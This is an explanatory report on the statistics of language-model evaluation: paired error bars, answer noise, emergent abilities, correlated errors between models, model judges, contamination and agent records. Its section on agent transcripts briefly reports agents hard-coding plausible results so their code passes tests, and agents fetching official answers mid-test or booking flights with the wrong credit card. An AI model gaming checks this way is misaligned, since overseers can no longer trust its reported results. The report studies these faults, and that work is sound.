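In a paired comparison, an evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. In the invented matrix of models A to D, D and A have the same score on items 1 to 5, and only D solves item 6. The differences are five zeros and a 1, and their average, 0.17, is D's lead over A.

The standard error estimates how much this lead would vary if the evaluator had drawn other items of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for n items, where d is the difference on one item and d̄ is the average difference:

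paired standard error = √[Σ(d − d̄)² ÷ (n(n − 1))]

For D and A, this is √(0.83 ÷ 30) = 0.17. Someone who has only the two averages and their standard errors must combine them as if the models had taken separate tests:

unpaired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The separate errors are 0.17 for D and 0.21 for A, which combine to 0.27 without pairing. Pairing reduces the error because D and A mostly succeed on the same items, so an easier or harder set of items would raise or lower both scores together.

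Pairing raises the error in the difference between A and B from 0.30 to 0.37. The larger figure is the right one to use because the two models succeed on different items, so a slightly different mix of items could put either well ahead, even though their averages are equal.

Six items are enough only to show the arithmetic. Evaluators usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, but this rule works only with about a hundred items or more.

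Suppose an old model solves 700 of 1,000 items and a new one solves 720. From the averages alone, the standard error of the two-point lead is 2.0 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The paired error depends on how often the models disagree:

| Only the old model solves | Only the new model solves | Paired standard error | Lead ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 40 items | 0.8 points | 2.6 |
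| 140 items | 160 items | 1.7 points | 1.2 |

The lead is significant in the first row but not in the second, although the averages are the same in both.

Miller's invented example shows how this can change a decision. The model Dreadnought beats the model Galleon on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, with paired standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7. Galleon wins only on maths, by 2.5 points, but this is the only significant difference because its standard error is 0.7.

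These formulas assume that the items are independent, but DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller recommends adding up the deviations (d − d̄) within each passage before squaring them, so that the passages count as the independent units. When Miller made the same kind of correction to an Anthropic model's DROP score, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The altered copies and repeated trials in HELM's records also need this correction.

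### How many items a comparison needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate how many items it needs to detect a given gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula comes to

n = 7.85 × variance of d ÷ gap²

Miller calculates that 969 items are needed to detect a gap of three points, and so advises that new tests have at least 1,000. But the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which would require only 727 items.

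For ordinary tests, however, even 1,000 items are too few to detect a three-point gap. Miller's case assumes that each score is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which varies less than a score of 0 or 1. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for right-or-wrong scores on most tests, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On that basis, detecting a three-point gap takes about 2,200 items if the models are right half the time, and 1,400 if they are right 80% of the time.

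Readers can also use the rule to judge a published comparison without the item-level records. The judgment is only rough because the rule comes from pairs of models with similar accuracy, and two models from the same family may well agree more often than a typical pair.

### The noise in a single answer

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

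total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Averaging doesn't reduce data noise, but pairing often does. Wang estimates how large a gap has to be before it is significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

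| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing scores and collecting repeated answers work much better together than separately. In most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise once the scores were paired, so repeated answers are often worth collecting. Many public archives store only one answer per item, however, and researchers who use them have to accept both kinds of noise.

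Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it is a poor substitute for averaging several answers to each question. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. Miller points out that this can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which averaging can't remove. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a code-understanding test, fit this account. Variation between questions (data noise) was larger at a temperature of 0.2, and variation within questions (prediction noise) was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

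Which noise matters depends on the purpose of the test. Data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of questions, is irrelevant if the questions are themselves the goal, as with a list of important unsolved problems. But most evaluators want to measure an ability that extends beyond the particular questions, so they underestimate the error if they repeat a run on the same questions and report only how much the average changes.

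### Items on which a larger model does worse

A model with a higher average can still be worse on some items, but real reversals are hard to tell from noise. Suppose a large model has an 80% chance of solving an item and a small one has a 60% chance. With one answer from each, the small model will be right and the large one wrong 12% of the time, even though the large model is better on the item.

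In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied five sizes of BERT, an early Google language model that is pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for a task. In a simple comparison on MNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, BERT-Large appeared worse than the next size down on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller model that differed only in the random settings of their fine-tuning disagreed on about 8% of items.

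Zhong and colleagues therefore pretrained ten copies of each model size and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 50 models per size. For each item, they compared the share of models at each size that solved it.

Some apparent reversals would still occur by chance. To estimate how many, the team divided the copies into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large ones. Because the groups have the same make-up, any difference between them on an item is noise. On MNLI, BERT-Large was about 10 points more accurate overall than the smallest size, BERT-Mini, but its copies did at least 40 percentage points worse on 4.22% of items. The mixed groups differed by that much, in the same direction, on only 0.35% of items, so at least 3.87% of items are real reversals.

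Across three tasks, BERT-Large was worse on at least 1% to 4% of items. The true shares may be higher because the method misses small reversals.

Wrong labels explain only some of the reversals. One of the researchers checked the labels of items that BERT-Mini nearly always solved and BERT-Large nearly always failed. These were mixed with ordinary items, and the researcher didn't know which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the reversed items had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of the ordinary ones. The researchers couldn't find a pattern in the correctly labelled reversed items, so users can't use the result to decide which questions to send to the smaller model.

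The same data help explain why improvements are hard to forecast. Across all items, the gain from BERT-Mini to the middle size was unrelated to the gain from the middle size to BERT-Large. But BERT-Large can't improve on an item that the middle size already solves every time. When Zhong and colleagues grouped items by the middle size's accuracy, the two gains were positively correlated in every group, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.33. A similar ceiling may have hidden a relationship between PaLM's successive improvements.

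### Reversals in current models

Training ten copies of a model is feasible for BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, but would cost far too much for a leading model today. Evaluators can instead ask one copy the same question many times. Wang used about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Models with similar overall accuracy tended to do similarly on individual problems. For most of the problems that weak models usually failed, a few of their answers were correct. A single stored success by a weak model is therefore poor evidence that it is better than a stronger model at that problem.

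Repeated answers to an item can show that a particular model does worse on it than a smaller model from the same family, but not that size is the reason, because another training run of the larger model might have solved the item.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes Sun and Wang's analysis of 4,569 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Average performance fell among the largest models on three of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, including one for following instructions and one for hard maths. The models differ in much besides size, so the decline could reflect how developers trained the largest ones.

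Berti and colleagues also report that as models get larger, accuracy on some questions falls and then rises, while on questions of a different difficulty it rises and then falls. When these trends cancel out, average accuracy looks flat even though many individual results change.

### Scoring stored answers again

Researchers can also use stored outputs to test whether a pattern comes from the models or from the scoring rule. The best-known case is the dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them. The dispute matters for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

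Three-digit addition is a typical example. Berti and colleagues report accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, and an answer has L tokens, then

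chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which is only an approximation. If each sum had a three-token answer, the formula would imply these values of p:

| Parameters | Fully correct answers | Implied accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The second step is also a much larger increase in size than the first. For each doubling in size, the share of fully correct answers rises by about 6 points in the first step and 19 in the second. Accuracy per token rises by about 19 points and then 13, so it shows no sudden acceleration.

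Small tests add to the effect. A model with p = 0.3 gets about 0.24% of five-token answers fully right. On a test of 100 items it will probably score zero, which would make the ability seem absent.

### The evidence for a mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to multiplication and addition problems from four sizes of GPT-3. When they scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on the longer ones jumped suddenly as model size increased. Improvement was much smoother when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or removed to make an answer correct. On larger sets of problems, even the small models solved more than chance would explain.

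They also found that more than 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had identified in BIG-bench occurred under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those metrics, because if most do, most jumps would occur under them anyway.

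Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on the stored outputs of Google's LaMDA. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped as the model grew, and scored them again with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options. The jumps disappeared. Suppose a wrong option has a probability of 40%, and the correct one rises from 35% to 45% as the model grows. The grade changes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score improves only a little.

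Schaeffer and colleagues could not repeat this for several other model families because the models' developers had not released the outputs. A matrix of zeros and ones would not have been enough. The item files that Batzner and colleagues designed can be used to compute new scores from the text, but the Brier score also requires the probability of each option.

### Jumps that remain

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a strange way to judge arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also consider the BIG-bench analysis too strict about what counts as a jump. The analysis divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next, and counts only scores above 100. In their example, results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score 8.5, although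 the last step looks like a jump. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might count too, but their example would still fall below that range.

New experiments are stronger evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. Once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, its accuracy began to rise sharply. Its Brier score and the probability it gave to the correct answer also began to improve sharply then, though neither measure is all-or-nothing.

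Zhao and colleagues (2026), as described by Berti and colleagues, offer an explanation that fits both sides' results. They trained many copies of small models and found that, around a certain size, some copies learned a task well while others failed almost completely. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, and the split between good and bad copies remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

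Suppose successful copies of a model score 80%, failed ones score 25%, and the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 10%, 50% and 90%. The average score over many copies rises steadily, from 30.5% to 52.5% to 74.5%. A developer who trains one copy of each size could easily see 25%, 25% and 80%. That jump is real for those three models, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the developer trained them again.

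Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not claim that such abilities were impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which ones reflect a change in how a model works internally.

A continuous score is usually better for forecasting, because it can show progress while exact-match accuracy is still close to zero. But a nearly right answer is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum or a working program. For that user, the sudden rise in exact-match accuracy is a real change in what the model can do.

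### When models make the same mistake

Paired comparison is precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. This tendency becomes a problem when people rely on one model to catch another's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option. They used stored answers from two sources:

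| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, expected by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42% |

The chance rate is lower for the leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors.

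Some pairs of models made surprisingly similar errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Neither average scores nor a matrix of right and wrong answers would show this similarity, because they don't record which wrong option each model chose.

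Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes all the answers into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same strength would reach. If both models give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3 = 65%. An observed agreement of 75% then gives a similarity of 0.28, while unrelated models would score 0.

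Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups on both tests.

### How much of the overlap is real

Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but real questions often have one tempting wrong answer. If two unrelated models chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they would agree 46% of the time, compared with 33% under an even spread. Part of the overlap may therefore reflect the questions rather than similarities between the models.

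Wrong answer keys are another possible cause, and could help explain why better models look more alike. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and two good models answer all 50 correctly. The records will contain 50 identical mistakes. If both models also fail 300 other questions, and give the same wrong answer to a third of them, they agree on 150 of 350 shared mistakes, or 43%. If they improve until they share only 50 real failures, the rate rises to 67%, even though they still give the same wrong answer to only a third of those.

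The finding still matters despite both problems, because a tempting wrong option can mislead both a model and its checker, whatever the reason. But the trend with accuracy would be more convincing if it also held on questions with carefully checked answer keys.

### When one model grades another

Evaluators often use a language model as a judge when no answer key exists. Kim and colleagues tested this practice by treating one model's answers as the key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and the model it grades gets 60 right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts 55 + 9 = 64 answers, four more than the model got right. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would reject its correct answers to the 20 questions the judge gets wrong.

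The real judges showed this pattern, overrating models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrating stronger ones. This makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is, which is a serious fault when testing whether a new model is better than the judge.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which have a key, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

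In a study by Goel and colleagues, all nine judge models gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Some of this tendency is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges and deserve high marks. But after the study controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Excluding the judge from a ranking, as some leaderboards do, is therefore not enough to make it fair.

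Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge-model pair against known answers. An evaluator can then use experts' marks on a random sample of answers to correct the judge's average, as AIPW corrects predicted scores. The correction needs a separate sample for each model because the judge's bias differs between models.

### When several models check each other

Some systems send the same question to several models and accept an answer if the models agree on it. This helps more when the models' errors are more independent. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and they give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so only 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. With the same accuracy, suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of the questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those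 cases. Then both are right on 72% of the questions and they give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

The models' accuracy is the same in both cases, but their agreement is much weaker evidence in the second. Adding a third model helps little if it makes the same mistakes. Someone choosing models for such a panel should therefore compare the models' responses to questions with known answers, and may do better with a slightly less accurate model that fails on different questions.

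Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Twenty language models rated 60 CVs for each of 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms considered the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used language models to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant rejected by one model had a much smaller chance of an interview at the other firms than if those firms had chosen at random.

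## Which models and abilities the records cover, and how they age

Most public item-level records come from open models, many of them closely related, answering written questions in English. HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard have stopped adding official results, and BIG-bench has no up-to-date leaderboard, so the models they cover are falling further behind the best ones. Records of AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, are newer but cost far more to produce.

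### Many models, few families

The models in a response matrix aren't a random sample. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, were adapted versions of models from a few large developers. Hugging Face's archive of the first version shows six model names near the top of its list. Three include "Phi-3" or "Llama3", model families from Microsoft and Meta, and a fourth ("L3-8B") is probably another Llama 3 variant.

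Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra variant adds little information about an item. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples like this, which for families of equal size is

effective number of models = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between two relatives' results on an item. With 100 models in ten families of ten and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is only 18. If half of the models solve an item, the standard error of its solve rate is about 12 percentage points instead of 5. Adding more variants of the same ten families could never raise the effective number above 20.

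Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that related models break the independence assumption behind their standard errors. They also point out that repeated answers from one model don't count as extra test-takers.

An uneven mix of model families can also bias estimates of an item's difficulty. If 90% of Llama variants solve an item but only 40% of other models do, the solve rate is 80% in a pool of 80 Llama variants and 20 other models, but 65% in a pool with 50 of each. Researchers can reduce this imbalance by giving each family equal weight, but they then have to decide which models belong to the same family.

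Removing one developer's models at a time hardly changed the MMLU-Pro statistics from OpenEval. This suggests that no single developer's models skew the statistics, but the check can't detect a bias that all developers share. As *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges, models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

### Why some cells are empty

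The Open LLM Leaderboard has the most models of any collection, but it tested only open models, so it has no results for GPT or Claude. HELM includes closed models, but far fewer models overall. Takayama and Shimizu note that some closed models don't provide answer probabilities. Some reasoning models don't give a direct probability for an answer either, because they write out their working first.

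Evaluators' choices create other gaps. In *HELM Arabic* (2025), a set of seven Arabic tests, Stanford CRFM switched off "thinking" in models where it was optional and excluded models where it was compulsory. This makes comparisons among the remaining models fairer, but items that need several steps of reasoning will look harder than they are for models used normally.

Agent records have the opposite imbalance, with mostly closed models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and seven of the models were closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, because they estimated the run would cost about $20,000. Leaving out strong models because they are expensive lowers a test's solve rates and makes its items look harder than they are.

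Item response theory can correct for this if enough models have taken more than one of the tests and which results are missing depends only on ability, but not if organisations decide what to publish after seeing the results. Suppose many models each have a true accuracy of 50% on a test with 50 items. If their developers publish only scores above 50%, the published scores will average about 56%.

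Coverage also depends on which benchmarks are in fashion. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reviewed 61 reports from major developers and found 190 different benchmarks in them, so two developers may choose different tests. Benchmarks can also stay popular after they stop being useful. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, researchers still widely used RealToxicityPrompts after 2024, although by 2023 it could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT.

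The range of abilities is also narrow. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks, and 44 were only in English, even though the team had searched specifically for multilingual ones. The nine agent benchmarks cover coding, web use, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity.

### HELM, BIG-bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard in late 2026

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The code and leaderboards are still available, and volunteers fix significant bugs and accept code for notable new models and tasks. People can still run HELM on a new model, but Stanford won't add the results to its leaderboards. HELM Arabic, from December 2025, was one of the last additions. Its newest models include GPT-5.1, which was about a year old by late 2026.

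According to the policy, HELM's tasks and models may stop working as companies change their services or withdraw old models, which makes the stored answers more valuable.

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, when a post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face described it as retired and recommended several leaderboards run by other groups. A commenter objected that independent developers had lost the place to compare their models with those of large companies. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as an archived project that had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023. The result files for both versions are still online, but their newest models date from early 2025.

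BIG-bench's records are the oldest. The task scores that Ye and colleagues collected end with models from 2022, such as PaLM. Akhtar and colleagues left the suite out of their study because they couldn't find recent enough leaderboard data for it. Some BIG-bench tasks stayed in use through BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six tests in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

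A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar and colleagues set two conditions: the top models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. To measure saturation, they compare the best score (s₁) with the fifth best (s₅) on a test of n items:

error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) ÷ error)²)

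The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team calls high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on the index's formula, which uses √n where the usual standard error uses n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results, but this treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.94. With the usual formula, it would be 0.13, which counts as low. When the team tried the usual formula, the benchmarks' order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many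 are saturated.

The index also covers only the first of the two conditions. If the five best models all scored about 20% on a hard test, the index would be high even though scores could still rise a lot. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the trend was not statistically significant. The saturation index was high for 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Larger tests had lower index values, partly because the formula includes test size.

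Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation, but they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, and four is too few to show this. They found that tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age, and they give BIG-Bench Hard as an example. That example may already be out of date, because many of the leaderboards they used leave out the newest models.

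### What saturated tests are still good for

A saturated test is a poor way to choose between the best models, but it may still separate small models well, such as those that run on a phone. Its records can also reveal a fault in a new release, if the new model fails items that its predecessor always solved.

Wrong answer keys become easier to find in one respect as models improve, because there are fewer failures to check. A model that scores 97% on a test of 1,000 items fails only 30, and a larger share of those failures is likely to come from faulty questions. Researchers can keep using old records to develop statistical methods, though a method that works on old models may fail on stronger ones, as regression did in the study of shortened tests.

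Saturation can be good news, because if the best models all score close to 100% on a valid test of a skill, they have probably mastered it. Item-level records help researchers check this by letting them see whether the last few failures come from faulty questions or from a kind of problem the models still can't solve.

### How test items get into training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items or their answers. Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks can be downloaded and people quote test questions in papers and forum posts. Tests can also enter training data more directly. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that some datasets for teaching models to follow instructions included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two of the six tests on Hugging Face's leaderboard. This was one of the reasons Hugging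 Face replaced all six in 2024.

Contamination is harder to trace when a new benchmark reuses questions from several older ones. A developer may remove the new benchmark from the training data but miss the older copies.

An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, found the official answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. Removing the test from the training data would not have prevented this.

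### Marker strings

Some benchmark files, including BIG-bench's task files, contain a long random code, often called a canary string, that should not appear anywhere else on the web. A developer can search the training data for the code and remove any document that includes it. An outsider can ask a finished model to complete the code. If the model succeeds, it was almost certainly trained on text that contained the code, although that text may not have included the test items.

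The marker protects a test only if developers look for it. It is also lost when someone copies a question into a forum post, translates it, or converts the file to another format and keeps only the question and answer. A model that can't complete the marker's code may therefore still have seen every item. It may also have seen the code without memorising it.

### Signs of contamination in item-level records

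If a benchmark's designers keep some items private, a researcher can compare a model's scores on the public and private items. The private ones may simply be harder, so it helps to subtract the same gap for other models:

unexplained gap = (public − private score) for this model − (public − private score) for other models

Suppose a model gets 85% on the public items and 70% on the private ones, while other models average 72% and 69%. The model's gap is 15 points and the other models' average gap is 3, which leaves 12 points that the difference in difficulty between the two sets doesn't explain.

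Item response theory offers another check. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is 0 has only a 5% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 3. If it solves eight out of ten such items, luck is extremely unlikely to be the reason. The model may have been trained on the answers, or it may be unusually good at the subject of those items. The stored outputs can help to distinguish the two. For example, if the model answers long calculations correctly without any working, or repeats a mistake from the answer key, that suggests it was trained on the answers.

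Both methods compare a model with others, so they can miss contamination that affects all the models. If every model has memorised a hard item, the item's estimated difficulty will be low and no model's correct answer will look unusual. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore treats signs of contamination as reasons to investigate, not as proof.

### Whether releasing answers makes contamination worse

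The main objection to releasing item-level records is that it puts more test material on the web. A file of responses may contain the question, the correct answer and hundreds of worked solutions. Training on such a file, even by accident, would help a model far more than training on a list of correct multiple-choice letters.

The OpenEval paper replies that secrecy about test items also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers can filter out known items more easily if they have a standard list of them, and outsiders can use the responses to check developers' claims that they did so. The paper also proposes three ways to limit the risk:

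- Benchmark designers can hold back some items for later tests. Outsiders then can't check those items for wrong answers.
- Archives can give access only to researchers who register and agree to conditions, such as not passing on the data. This depends on people keeping to the agreement.
- Evaluators can publish the records after a fixed delay, such as one round of evaluations. By then, the records may be too late for anyone choosing between current models, but they are still useful for studying the items.

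The reply is convincing for tests that are already public, since another copy does little extra harm and the responses add a lot of information. It is weaker for private tests, because a published list of items helps only if developers use it to filter their data. According to the paper itself, nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

Evaluators who don't want to reveal a test's questions can still publish a response matrix with numbered items and scores. The matrix is enough to calculate each item's solve rate and discrimination, and to fit item response models. Other researchers can then identify suspicious items by number and ask the test's owner to check them.

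Even when a test's questions aren't released, an evaluator normally has to send every question to the company that runs a closed model in order to test it. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily confirm that it has kept that promise.

### The work of releasing records

Some evaluators also object that releasing records is too much work. The OpenEval paper responds, as Burnell and colleagues do, that evaluators already have the results. Evaluators still have to convert, check and upload the files, though converters for common harnesses do part of this.

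This is a good answer for a single evaluation, but the paper accepts that maintaining a shared archive takes separate, ongoing funding and work. Someone has to pay for storage (more than a terabyte for HELM's original project alone), correct errors and help contributors. HELM's move to maintenance mode shows that even a well-known project can run out of people to do this.

Licences and privacy can rule out a full release. An evaluator may have permission to use exam questions but not to republish them. Medical questions may come from real patients' notes, and an agent's log may contain names, emails or passwords. Asking users to register doesn't remove these restrictions, as the paper acknowledges. Evaluators may still be able to publish scores without the text.

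### What an agent's record needs to contain

A prompt, an answer and a score are usually enough to understand what happened on an ordinary test question. But an agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching the web, opening files and running code. Its results also depend on its scaffold, the prompts, tools and control software around the model.

The record must therefore include every tool call and its response. It must also include the state of the environment, because the same instruction can be a different task on another day. For example, if an agent has to find the cheapest flight on a live website, nobody can check its answer later without a copy of the pages it saw. The optional item files that Batzner and colleagues designed can hold tool calls and logs from the agent's computer.

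A single score can also hide how much harm an agent did. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it gives no answer or leaks the user's credit card details. They found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights.

Repeated attempts matter more for agents than for most question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a customer service test, in which an agent's performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had a 60% chance of success, only 1.7% of tasks would pass eight independent runs (0.6⁸). The agent must therefore have been more reliable on some tasks than on others, which one attempt per task can't show.

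Evaluators also need to record what each attempt cost. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes a measure that fixes a target score and finds the lowest spending at which an agent reaches it. In this invented example, two agents try three tasks with up to $10 for each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Solved for $1 | Solved for $2 | Solved for $8 |
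| Agent B | Solved for $3 | Solved for $3 | Not solved |

With a limit of $3 per task, both agents solve two tasks, though A needs a limit of only $2 to do so. A can solve all three with a limit of $8. B never solved all three, so the limit it would need is unknown. A researcher can work this out from item-level costs, but not from each agent's average score and total cost.

Token counts are worth keeping alongside prices, because prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. In their comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and price on only one of eight benchmarks, but on three when they used token counts instead of prices.

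### Faults that only the transcripts revealed

Kapoor and colleagues collected logs of 21,730 attempts, totalling about 2.5 billion tokens. That is about 115,000 tokens per attempt, compared with about 700 per query in HELM's original study. This was too much to read, so they used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. Their main analysis covers 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. They checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, so they could estimate how often the tool raised false alarms but not how much it missed.

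The most serious fault was in an agent included in the official code for TAU-bench (also written τ-bench). The agent's prompt contained solved examples, some of which were real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and then removed the agent's results. Its scores alone would have made it look like a good agent.

AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they had no answer. The scoring program treated these explanations as attempts, which lowered the models' scores. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests.

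Other failures had little to do with the model's ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not always have caused the failure, but researchers should read the transcript before treating a score of zero on such a task as evidence about the model's ability.

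### What evaluations cost

Hugging Face's article compares the cost of testing one model or agent once:

| Test | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HELM in 2022, commercial models | $85 to $10,926 | 42 tasks |
| ScienceAgentBench | $0.19 to $77 | 102 data analysis tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $4 to $1,600 | 50 software problems |
| GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 | Research questions that need web searches |
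| MLE-bench | About $5,500 | 75 machine learning competitions |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | Replicating 20 research papers |

PaperBench's total cost is close to the top of HELM's range, but it covers only 20 items, at about $475 each. With so few items, scores are imprecise and item statistics are weak evidence of any wider ability.

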